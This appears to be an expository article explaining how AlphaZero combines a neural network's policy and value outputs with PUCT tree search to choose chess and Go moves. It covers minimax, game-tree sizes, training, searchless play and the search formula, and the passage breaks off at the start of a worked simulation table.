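# How AlphaZero's neural network and tree search choose a move, and why they cannot prove it best

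## Game trees, best moves and the branching factor

AlphaZero, a computer program from the London laboratory DeepMind, was given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and learned each game by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which rates the legal moves and estimates who is winning, with a tree search, which uses those ratings to look ahead along a limited number of lines (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

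The nodes of the game tree are positions. A position is everything about the state of a game that affects what may happen next, so two chessboards that look identical can be different positions. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) included the pieces on the board, which side has the move, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), what the last move was (which affects one kind of pawn capture), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, because fifty without either make a draw.

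Chess players count a move by White and Black's reply as one move. Programmers call a single move by one player a ply, so a forty-move game lasts eighty plies. A game tree starts with the current position at the top and has a branch for each legal move, leading to the resulting position. Each new position branches in the same way until every line ends in a finished game, called a leaf.

### Minimax

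Once the leaves have results, the rest of the tree can be filled in from the bottom up. Write +1 for a win for White, 0 for a draw and −1 for a win for Black. Suppose White has three moves, Black has four replies to each, and the game ends there:

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Result if Black replies well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
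| C | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Black chooses last and wants the lowest number, so each row is worth its minimum. White therefore chooses the row with the highest minimum, which is B, at 0. Move A has the best average in the table and wins against three of Black's four replies, but it loses because Black picks the fourth.

This procedure is called minimax, and on a deeper tree it alternates the same two steps. The value V(s) of a position s is the game's result if the game is over. Otherwise, V(s) is the maximum of V over the positions one ply later if White is to move, and the minimum if Black is to move.

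### What makes a move best

When minimax searches all the way to finished games, the number it gives a position is the position's game-theoretic value, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. Every chess position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw that either side can secure. Shannon, drawing on the game theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, explained that this follows from the absence of chance and hidden information. The argument also needs the game to end. The drawing rules ensure this in chess, although Labelle's *The longest possible chess game* gives a maximum length of 8,848.5 moves. In Go, a rule against repeating an earlier position can ensure it.

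A best move is a move that keeps the game-theoretic value of the position. Move a is best in position s if the position after a also has the value V(s). This definition is broader than ordinary usage. Several moves can be best at once, and a drawn position may have a dozen. A best move need not be the fastest win, since for a perfect player, in Shannon's words, the "smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one". In Go, a move that cuts a winning margin from twenty points to half a point is still a best move if only winning counts. In a lost position every legal move is best, because no move can lower the value further, even if one would be far harder than the rest for a human opponent to answer.

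The fifty-move count prevents a player who is content with slow wins from holding a winning position forever. The count is part of the position, so a move that delays the win too long and lets the draw rule take effect changes the value from a win to a draw, and is therefore not a best move.

A position can have a value that nobody knows. Shannon called the result an existence theorem and added that nobody had a practical method for sorting chess positions into the three classes. He did show by reasoning alone that if the rules let players pass, White could at least draw from the starting position. White plays a winning first move if there is one and otherwise passes. After a pass, Black faces White's problem in mirror image, and since White had no winning move, neither does Black. The proof examines no lines of play and leaves open whether White has a winning first move, so White cannot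 use it to decide what to do.

### Width and depth

The branching factor, b, is the number of legal moves in a position, usually averaged over a game. If every position has b moves, there are b positions after one ply, b × b after two, and b^d after d plies, so a full tree of depth d has b^d leaves. With b = 35, about 97 percent of all the nodes are in the bottom layer.

Shannon used a branching factor of about 30 for chess, based on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's averages over a large number of master games. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, used 35. In an analysis posted on the question-and-answer site Chess Stack Exchange, David Barnes found an average of 31 across more than 2.5 million games. The usual figure for Go, which Allis also used, is about 250. Four plies produce about 1.5 million lines in chess at b = 35 and 3.9 billion in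 Go at b = 250.

The number of legal moves varies widely around these averages. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game, and a player in check may have only one. An empty Go board has 361 points to play on, and the choice shrinks as stones fill it. In nine men's morris, an old board game with few pieces, Allis reported anything from 1 to over 50 moves once the opening is over. This variation also affects estimates of the tree's size. If the players alternately have 10 and 60 moves, the average is 35, but two plies give 600 lines, not the 1,225 predicted by 35². Over eighty plies, using the average overstates the size of the tree by a factor of more than a trillion. Any figure of the form b^d is therefore only a rough guide to the number of zeros.

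Width alone says little about how hard a game is. Allis estimated the size of several games' trees from the typical number of moves and the typical length:

| Game | Legal moves per position | Typical length in plies | Lines of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 2.8 | 70 | 10^31 |
| Nine men's morris | 10 | 50 | 10^50 |
| Go-moku (five in a row) | 225, falling by one each ply | 30 | 10^70 |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | 10^123 |
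| Go | 250 | 150 | 10^360 |

Go-moku's branching factor is about six times that of chess, but its games are short, and its tree is smaller by a factor of 10^53. Allis solved the game in 1992. The smaller tree was not the only reason, since a threat to complete five in a row leaves the opponent very few sensible replies. Still, the example shows that a large branching factor does not by itself make a game impossible to solve.

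### How many games, how many positions

Shannon estimated that a full calculation of chess would have to cover 10^120 lines, which is the best-known number in this field. With about 30 legal moves, a move by White and a reply by Black give 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, or roughly 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs, and 10^3 multiplied by itself 40 times is 10^120. Shannon thought this conservative, because his 40 moves end when one player resigns, and a machine would have to calculate on to checkmate. He wrote that at one line per microsecond the first move would take more than 10^90 years, although the division actually gives about 10^106.

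The estimate covers only games of ordinary length. The rules permit far more games, most of them absurdly long and aimless. For Go, the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (2016) puts the number of possible games above a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

The same position can appear many times in a game tree, because different sequences of moves can lead to it. For example, a chess game in which White advances the queen's pawn and then the pawn beside it can reach the same position as a game with those two moves in the other order, so the tree contains that position twice. After ten plies from the start of a chess game, there are about 69 trillion possible sequences of moves but only about 85 billion different positions, an average of some 800 sequences per position. Even for a Go board of two points by two, Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics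 of Go*, counted 386,356,909,593 possible games but only 57 legal positions.

The current estimate for chess is about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. Tromp (2025) explains in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* how he arrived at it in 2021. He first built a set of 8.7 × 10^45 positions that was certain to include every legal one, and drew two million of them at random. For each, he and his helpers found either a game that leads to it or a proof that no game does. Roughly 5.5 percent were legal, and the margin of error on the total is under one percent. Shannon's rough figure of 10^43 was closer than that of Allis, who dismissed it as too low and guessed 10^50, which was too high by a factor of about 200,000.

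Even 4.8 × 10^44 overstates the number of positions likely to arise in the chess that people play. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams*, proved that fewer than 4 × 10^37 arrangements of the pieces are possible if no pawn ever promotes. Nearly all legal positions therefore come from games in which pawns have promoted, and many must contain combinations of queens, rooks and knights that no sensible game would produce.

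Tromp and Farnebäck counted the legal Go positions exactly, without sampling. A position is legal if every connected group of stones touches an empty point, and their method counts such positions column by column without listing them. The full board has about 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions, which is 1.2 percent of all the ways to leave each point empty or place a black or white stone on it.

A method that recognises positions it has already met needs to work out each one's value only once, so calculating chess completely would mean working out closer to 10^44 values than to 10^120. Shannon considered a "dictionary" with the right move for every position but rejected it as unfeasible because it would need 10^43 entries, and it is still unfeasible today.

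### Shannon's two strategies

A program that cannot search to the end of the game has to stop and judge unfinished positions. Shannon proposed a formula that adds up the material on each side, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. Minimax then uses these scores the same way it uses real results. In Shannon's own example, White's three moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White chooses the first. A score of +1 means an advantage of about one pawn, but it is still an estimate because minimax calculated it from estimated scores.

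The better a program judges positions, the less it has to search. In Nim, a game of removing matches from piles, a simple test on the binary digits of the pile sizes always shows which player can force a win, so a machine using that test can play perfectly by looking one ply ahead. A machine with no judgement would have to search every line to the end of the game. Chess programs have always worked between these extremes, and Shannon described two ways of doing so.

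Shannon's type A strategy searches every line of play to a fixed depth and scores the resulting positions. Searching three moves for each side means scoring about 10^9 positions, which takes over sixteen minutes at one microsecond each. Stopping at a fixed depth can also make the scores misleading. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen and just before Black recaptures, the formula scores White as a queen ahead.

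The type B strategy looks only at selected moves and follows them until the position is quiet enough for a score to be reliable. Shannon took the idea from human play. When de Groot asked one chess master to think aloud, the master considered 44 positions in all before choosing a move. A type B program needs a second formula to rate whether each move is worth exploring, and Shannon wanted high ratings for checks, captures and attacks. He also saw a danger in screening out moves that look bad. A move that leaves a piece where the opponent can take it is sometimes the strongest on the board, and a program that never explores it cannot discover this.

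According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms, including alpha-beta pruning (a way to skip branches that cannot affect the result), shifted the balance towards type A. Most later programs stayed closer to type A but used some of type B's selectivity. Silver and colleagues place AlphaZero in Shannon's selective tradition. In chess it examined about 80 thousand positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, a conventional program that it beat in a match at one minute per move. At that rate, AlphaZero would examine 4.8 million positions in a full minute. Spread evenly over all legal moves at b = 35, they would fill a tree little more than four plies deep.

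## What the neural network supplies: a policy and a value

The neural network that guides AlphaZero's search is a long calculation whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Silver and colleagues write it as a function:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is a position and θ stands for all the network's weights. The policy p is a list of numbers, one for each move, that add up to 1. The search stores the number for move a as the prior P(s,a). The value v is a number from −1 to +1 that estimates the expected result for the player whose turn it is, so +0.4 favours Black when Black is to move. One pass through the network produces both p and v.

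### From board planes to moves

The chess network receives a stack of 119 8-by-8 grids, called planes. Twelve of them show where the pieces stand, one for each of the six types of piece on each side. Each has a 1 on every square where that type of piece stands and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before. The network receives these 14 planes for the current position and each of the seven before it, which makes 112.

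Each of the last seven planes holds the same number on all 64 squares. One gives the colour of the player to move, one gives the number of moves played, four give the castling rights, and one gives the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which is used for the fifty-move rule. No plane shows whether the last move permits an en passant capture, but the network can infer this by comparing the current position with the previous one. The planes don't include the piece values or pawn weaknesses that Shannon wrote into his formula, so the network has to learn anything of that sort.

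The policy comes out as a stack of 8 by 8 by 73 numbers, or 4,672 in all. The 8 by 8 part gives the square that a piece leaves, and the 73 part gives the way it moves:

| Kind of move | How the count arises | Planes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight or diagonal | 8 directions × 7 distances | 56 |
| Knight's move | 8 possible jumps | 8 |
| Promotion to a knight, bishop or rook | 3 pieces × 3 pawn directions | 9 |

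The 56 planes for straight and diagonal moves cover every piece except the knight. A pawn that reaches the last rank by one of these moves becomes a queen. Many of the 4,672 codes describe moves that would leave the board. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, uses a list of only 1,862 moves, according to the project's *Alphazero Primer*. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves and got almost the same result, but training was slightly slower.

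The network's calculation does not include the rules of chess, so the policy gives some probability to illegal moves. The program then uses the rules to set the illegal entries to zero, and divides the others by their sum. If three legal moves have 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and illegal moves have the remaining 0.50, the legal moves' priors become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The formula that produces the policy always gives positive numbers, so a legal move's prior can be tiny but never exactly zero.

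### The training loop and the loss

The weights start random, and AlphaZero plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations and records the share of visits each legal move received, as a list called π. During training it picks its move at random in proportion to those shares. When the game ends, AlphaZero labels every position in it with the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the perspective of the player to move.

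Each training step takes 4,096 recorded positions and changes the weights slightly to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The value v is trained to minimize (z − v)², where z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is 0.8², or 0.64. Similar positions can end differently, so the best the network can do is predict the average result. If ten such games give six wins, three draws and one loss, the average squared error is lowest at v = 0.5.

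A chess position's game-theoretic value is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, but v can fall between these, at 0.5 for example. This is because v estimates how AlphaZero's own training games end, and the players in those games are imperfect and choose their moves partly at random. If they often fail to convert a forced win, v will be well below 1 even though the game-theoretic value is 1. A v of 0 is ambiguous because it fits both a dead draw and a position that each side wins half the time. Leela's network avoids this ambiguity by giving separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, which the search combines into one number.

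The policy is trained to reduce the cross-entropy, −π·log p, which multiplies each move's share of the search visits (π) by the logarithm of the network's prediction (p), adds up the results and changes the sign. Suppose a search gave three moves 480, 240 and 80 of its 800 visits, so that π is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while the network had predicted (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The cross-entropy is then about 1.40. A perfect prediction would lower it only to 0.90, because the visits were spread over several moves. Training corrects each move's raw score in proportion to π − p, so here it raises the first move's score, lowers the third's and leaves the second's unchanged.

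The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit details specific to the games it trained on.

For chess, DeepMind ran 700,000 training steps in nine hours, on positions from 44 million games. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to play the games and 64 to train the network.

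### What a prior means

The prior P(s,a) predicts the share of visits that a search from position s would give to move a. AlphaZero picks its training moves in proportion to visits, so the prior also predicts how often AlphaZero would play the move in training.

The priors of all the legal moves in a position add up to 1, so a move's prior is not the probability that the move is best. If two moves tie for best, each is best with probability 1, but their priors can add up to at most 1. In a drawn position with a dozen moves that all hold the draw, most of those moves will have priors below 0.1, although none of them is a mistake.

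P(s,a) stays fixed during the search, so it is not a prior in the Bayesian sense, which is a probability given to a hypothesis before the evidence arrives and then revised by Bayes' rule. The search instead updates visit counts and mean values. Under PUCT, the rule for choosing the next move to explore, P(s,a) matters less as a move collects visits.

Even a perfect prediction of visit counts would be an imperfect guide to good moves. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call visit counts a noisy proxy for the move that gives a network without search its best chance of winning. One source of noise is that the search started from an earlier network's priors, so the visit counts partly reflect those priors.

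A winning move can have a low prior. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) show a position in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* where Leela's policy gives only 5.8 percent to a move that forces checkmate in two. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first partway through the network's calculation but not at the end. In 87.3 percent of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the policy's top choice is a quiet move instead.

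The priors in these puzzles also predict visits poorly. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, the right move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average. The network's value output helps to explain this, because in 97.0 percent of the puzzles it was higher after the right move than after the policy's choice, which pushes a search that tries both moves toward the right one.

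### Why the loop improves, and what can stall it

A search guided by the network usually finds better moves than the policy alone, because it examines the moves that could follow. Training moves the policy towards the result of that search, so the next search starts with better priors and can use more of its simulations on good lines. The games get better too, and their results become a better guide to what a position is worth. Google DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that introduced this loop, as becoming "its own teacher". *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as repeatedly distilling a network's search back into the network.

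The loop can start from random weights because the rules supply some correct information. A simulation that reaches checkmate returns the true result, and so does a finished game. The network can learn first about positions near the end of the game, and its estimates of those positions then help the search judge earlier positions.

A round of training is not guaranteed to improve the network. AlphaGo Zero let a new network take over the self-play games only if it won more than 55 percent of its games against the old one. AlphaZero dropped this test and always uses the latest weights for self-play.

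The policy stops improving when the search's move probabilities π equal the network's probabilities p, because the correction π − p is then zero. This can happen because the policy is already right, but also because the search ran too few simulations to correct a bad prior, or because the value estimate has the same error as the policy. Both players in a training game use the same network, so if neither player finds the reply that punishes a bad move, the game's result will not show that the move was bad.

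Training can keep overlooking a good move that has a low prior, because the search seldom visits the move and the low visit count becomes the training target for the prior. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors of the current position during training, so that the search sometimes tries low-prior moves. Miłosz and colleagues observed a related problem when they gave one of Leela's networks further training through games played without search. The network learned to favor many winning moves that its policy had ranked second or third, but none that had started with a probability below about 5 percent.

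The network also learns only from the kinds of positions its games produce. Sandmann and colleagues think their puzzle positions most likely never occurred in Leela's training. If they had, the loss would have pushed the policy strongly towards the solutions. In practice, the gains from training level off, and Monroe and colleagues took their training data from the part of a 2024 run where Leela's strength had stopped rising.

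### How well the network plays without search

A network can choose a move without tree search in two ways. It can play the move with the highest prior, which takes one evaluation. Or it can estimate the value of the position after each legal move and play the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The second method takes about 20 to 30 evaluations in chess. It is strictly speaking a one-ply search, although researchers call both methods searchless.

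The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of the time. The ratings below come from four sources. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) covers AlphaGo Zero. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested AlphaZero and an earlier Leela network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), and Monroe and colleagues tested a newer Leela network. The last row is from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which describes a chess program trained by self-play on a small budget.

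| Program | Policy alone | Value alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 (400 simulations) |
| Leela, earlier network | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 (400 simulations) |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |
| Small-budget self-play program | 1,658 | – | 3,251 (100,000 simulations) |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela rows share a rating scale, but within every row the full program is rated far above the policy alone. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, DeepMind's 2015 program, which used search and had a rating of 3,144. The full AlphaGo Zero was rated 2,130 points above its policy, which in theory means that the policy would win about one game in 200,000. For the small-budget program, search added 1,593 points, but the last tenfold increase in simulations added only 137.

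Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play chess without search. They had Stockfish score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion scores. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict these scores. The largest had 270 million weights and reached a rating of 2,299 in their tournament of chess programs and 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

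Those two ratings of the same network differ by nearly 600 points, which shows how much a rating depends on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues described the network's play as grandmaster level based on the Lichess result. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because nobody has tested these networks in long games, where human players have time to think.

The strongest searchless results of 2026 improve modestly on this. Monroe and colleagues' Chessformer policy uses one evaluation per move and rated 75 points above the 270-million-weight transformer, which needs an evaluation for every legal move. Each rating has a margin of error of 36 or 37 points, so the exact lead is uncertain. Starting from the Chessformer network, Miłosz and colleagues gained about 17 more points through self-play without search. A version they trained only on puzzles solved more puzzles than any other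 version but lost 258 points of playing strength, so success at puzzles is a poor measure of overall play.

*CHSM8* (2026) rates DeepMind's transformers higher, at up to 2,584, on a scale set by games against Stockfish. In that test, a transformer with 136 million weights scored higher than the one with 270 million, whereas Ruoss and colleagues found the opposite. Small differences in measured strength between searchless networks are therefore not very reliable.

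The policy's weakness is clearest when a win takes several moves. Miłosz and colleagues report that the Chessformer policy solved 99.9 percent of mate-in-one puzzles but only 58.0 percent of mate-in-five puzzles.

### Does the network propose and the search evaluate?

AlphaZero's network proposes moves and also supplies most of the evaluations. Unless a simulation reaches the end of a game, the value it passes back up the tree is the network's estimate, v. The search chooses which positions to evaluate and averages the results, but averaging does not remove an error shared by all the values. The table above shows that the value is useful even with very little search. All three programs with both ratings were rated 92 to 215 points higher when they chose moves by value than when they chose them by policy.

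In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that Leela's policy network does some calculation of its own. This conflicts with the summary, which also suggests that the policy works by pattern recognition alone and leaves all calculation to the search. They studied the earlier Leela network from the table. Ruoss and colleagues describe that network as convolutional, an older design suited to images, but Jenner and colleagues, who examined its inner workings, describe a transformer that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

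Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 difficult puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each solution starts with a move by the player, a reply, and a second move by the player. If the network looks ahead, the square where the second move will land should affect its choice of the first. To test this, they replaced the network's numbers for one square at a time with numbers from a slightly altered position. Replacing those for the second move's landing square reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Replacing those for most other squares had a far smaller effect.

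They also found that one component of the network often carries this information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking this single connection sharply reduced the odds of the correct move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple formula to predict the later move from the network's internal numbers. It gave the correct landing square 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when they applied the same method to a network with random weights.

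These experiments covered one line of play in puzzles chosen to require calculation, so they do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found signs that the network looks up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though the results varied greatly between positions. These studies did not examine AlphaZero's own network, which was convolutional.

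Look-ahead inside the network does not make its answer reliable. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles that the policy gets wrong and found the same signs of look-ahead. The network's last layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves. When they altered the network's internal numbers to weaken this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The network also does the same fixed amount of calculation for every position, whereas a tree search can continue until time runs out.

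The value is so useful that a program might not need a policy output. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained networks that output only a value, and they used no tree search in training. The training target for each position is the best value available one ply later, and the program plays the move that leads to that best value.

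Match scores range from −1 (every game lost) to +1 (every game won). The value-only program scored −0.09 at Connect Four and +0.38 at Hex on a 7 by 7 board against the researchers' own version of AlphaZero, which used 512 simulations per move. The value-only program made at most 7 evaluations per move at Connect Four and 49 at Hex. It lost at Othello and 9 by 9 Go to MiniZero, another AlphaZero-type program, which used 200 simulations per move.

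The defeats at the larger games do not show that a separate policy output is needed. MiniZero had both a policy and a tree search, and the value-only program had neither, so either or both could explain the result. Boige and colleagues also put their value network into MiniZero's search and kept MiniZero's policy. This made MiniZero stronger, which suggests that their values were good but does not show how well they work without a policy. They suggest that a policy would help in games with many legal moves by directing effort to the promising ones, but they did not test this or try chess or full-size Go.

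A chess program can be very strong without a learned policy. Stockfish now uses a neural network to estimate values, but it still uses a classical search, with handwritten rules to decide which moves to examine first. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating in April 2026 as 3,652, against 3,444 for Leela, which has a learned policy. To measure what the policy contributes to a program like AlphaZero, one would have to run the same search with the same value network twice, once with the learned priors and once with equal priors for every legal move.

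## How the search decides which move to explore next

Every simulation starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it leaves the part of the tree already built. At each position on the way down, AlphaZero picks a move using a formula called PUCT, short for "predictive upper confidence bounds applied to trees". The formula favors moves with high values so far but also tries others, because a search that always picked the move with the best value would never return to a good move whose first evaluation was too low. It doesn't give every move equal attention, because that would use most of the simulations on bad ones.

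### From random playouts to PUCT

The formula comes from computer Go. Nobody had found a good equivalent of Shannon's scoring formula for Go, where most positions are too unsettled to score. Some programmers used random playouts instead. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this many times and averages the results.

Rémi Coulom's 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* combined playouts with a growing tree. His program Crazy Stone stored the positions near the root (the current position) and steered later playouts towards the moves that had done well there. It won a tournament on the 9 by 9 board ahead of eight other entrants, though Coulom thought luck was probably a main factor. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won only 25 to 36 percent of its games, and most of its losses came from tactics too deep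 for its search to find.

The same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took their selection rule from the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, and each pull both earns money and gives information about one machine. A known solution, UCB1, is to pull the machine with the highest value of

average payout so far + √(2 ln t / s)

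where t is the number of pulls in total and s the number on that machine. The second term is large for a machine with few pulls, because its average is still unreliable. Kocsis and Szepesvári's method, UCT, treats every position in the tree as its own row of machines, with one machine for each legal move. Fu (2018), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, points out that an algorithm he and his colleagues published in 2005 had already used such bounds, for decisions under uncertainty in general.

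UCB1 has to pull every machine once before it can compare them, which is slow when there are 250. *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context* (Rosin, 2009), written with Go in mind, adds a predictor that gives each machine a weight before the first pull. Each machine's score is then reduced by a penalty inversely proportional to its weight, so a machine with weight 0.1 has six times the penalty of one with weight 0.6. All the penalties shrink as pulls accumulate.

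Rosin also proved a limit on how much the gambler can lose by not always pulling the best machine. Ignoring constants, his limit is lower than UCB1's when the best machine's weight is above 1/√K, where K is the number of machines. For 250 machines, this threshold is about 6 percent.

DeepMind's AlphaGo used a variant of PUCT in 2016. AlphaZero's formula keeps Rosin's idea of a predictor but multiplies the exploration bonus by the prior, whereas Rosin subtracted a penalty, so his proof does not cover AlphaZero's version. In *PUCT formula*, on a computer Go mailing list, Sheppard (2018) agreed with another member that the exploration terms in the published papers are inconsistent. According to Straka (2024), in *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero*, none of DeepMind's papers on these programs explains why the formula changed. The main argument for the formula is therefore that the programs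 using it play well.

### One simulation, step by step

Before the first simulation, the network evaluates the current position, which gives each legal move its prior. A simulation then has four steps:

1. Select. The program calculates the PUCT score of every legal move, follows the highest, and does the same in the next position. It stops when it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, or the end of the game.
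2. Expand. It adds the new position to the tree and lists the legal moves there, each with a visit count of 0.
3. Evaluate. One pass through the network gives the priors of those moves and the value v of the position. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result.
4. Back up. The program retraces its path to the root. For each move on the path, it adds 1 to the visit count N(s,a) and includes the new value in the mean Q(s,a).

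The value v is from the perspective of the player to move in the new position, so the program flips its sign at each move on the way back up the tree. Suppose White plays a move, Black replies, and the network gives the resulting position a value of +0.3 for White. The program records −0.3 for Black's reply and +0.3 for White's move. Since every Q is from the perspective of the player choosing that move, the program can pick the move with the highest score on either side's turn, and the search therefore models an opponent who is trying to win.

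Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, write the update of the mean as

new Q = Q + (v − Q) / n

where n is the number of visits including the new one. If four visits averaged 0.20 and a fifth returns 0.70, the new mean is 0.20 + 0.50/5 = 0.30.

In practice, programs run several simulations at once, because modern processors work best when they evaluate many positions together. A second simulation that starts before the first has finished would otherwise follow the same path. One remedy, which the Leela Chess Zero project (Lc0) describes, is to count each unfinished simulation as a loss for the moves on its path, which steers the next simulation elsewhere. Lc0 instead raises those moves' visit counts and leaves their average values unchanged until the real values arrive.

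Different orders of moves can lead to the same position. In their own chess program, Czech and colleagues merged these duplicates, which reduced memory use by 30 to 70 percent and let the program reuse earlier evaluations.

The name "Monte Carlo tree search" is now partly historical. Coulom's program evaluated positions with random playouts, which Straka's lecture slides call the "Monte Carlo" part of the method. AlphaGo in 2016 still used playouts alongside a value network. AlphaGo Zero dropped them but still rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation. AlphaZero does neither. During training, it adds random noise to the priors at the root. Outside training, a search that evaluated one position at a time would give the same result on every run.

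The averaging comes from earlier programs that used playouts. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) lists the same adaptive selection and averaging for playout-based search and for self-play programs such as AlphaZero. The only difference in his comparison is that a trained network provides the evaluations in the self-play programs.

### The PUCT formula

In position s, AlphaZero follows the move a with the highest value of

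Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

The first term, Q(s,a), favours moves that have done well so far. The rest is an exploration bonus. It is proportional to the prior P(s,a), so a move with twice the prior gets twice the bonus for the same number of visits. Each visit to a move increases the denominator, which reduces that move's bonus, and the first visit halves it. Each visit to any move in the position also increases N(s), so a move's bonus slowly rises while the search visits other moves.

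N(s) is the number of visits to the position. In Lc0's version, this includes the visit that added the position to the tree, so N(s) is 1 when the program first chooses a move there. Czech and colleagues count only visits to the position's moves, so N(s) is 0 at that point. All the bonuses are then 0 too, so the priors cannot affect the first choice.

The factor c sets how much exploration counts against results, and it grows slowly with the number of visits:

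c = ln((1 + N(s) + 19,652) / 19,652) + 1.25

DeepMind's Matthew Lai posted the two constants in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018). In a training search of 800 simulations, c rises only from 1.25 to 1.29, but after a million visits it is 5.2, so a long search explores more widely than it would if c stayed fixed. Straka notes that DeepMind published no experiments to support these numbers.

The right size for c depends on the scale of the values. A scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win is twice as wide as one from 0 to 1, so c has to double to leave the choices unchanged. Czech and colleagues therefore start c at 2.5.

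An unvisited move has no mean value, so the program must assume one. According to Lc0, AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw. This makes the search try more moves in bad positions than in good ones, because an untried move at 0 looks better than moves that have returned −0.5 but worse than moves that have returned +0.5.

Czech and colleagues treat unvisited moves as losses, giving them a value of −1. Sources that assume 0 instead may be using a different scale, since 0 means a loss if values run from 0 to 1. Leela estimates an unvisited move's value by taking the mean value of the current position and subtracting an amount that depends on the total prior of the moves already tried, on the reasoning that the remaining moves have low priors and are probably worse.

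UCT's bonus is C · √(ln N(s) / N(s,a)), where C is a constant. The table compares the two bonuses in a position with 100 visits, with C = √2 for UCT, which matches UCB1, and c = 1.5 for PUCT:

| Visits to the move | UCT | PUCT, prior 0.6 | PUCT, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 9.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3.03 | 4.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

UCT has no prior, so it gives the same bonus to all moves with the same number of visits. Its bonus for an unvisited move is infinite, which forces the program to try every move once, whereas PUCT can leave a move untried for as long as other moves score higher. PUCT's bonus also shrinks faster as a move collects visits, because it is roughly inversely proportional to their number, while UCT's is inversely proportional to their square root. But PUCT's bonus grows faster for a move that the search passes over.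 If the position goes from 100 visits to 10,000 and the move gets none of the new visits, PUCT's bonus becomes ten times as large, while UCT's bonus for a move stuck at one visit grows by only 41 percent.

### Ten simulations of a small search

Suppose a position has three legal moves. A has a prior of 0.6 and returns 0.1 every time the program tries it. B has a prior of 0.3 and returns 0.4, and C has a prior of 0.1 and returns −0.2. In a real search the returned values would change from visit to visit, but constant values make the effect of the formula easier to see. With c fixed at 1.5, unvisited moves at 0 and N(s) starting at 1, the scores are:

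| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.150 | A |
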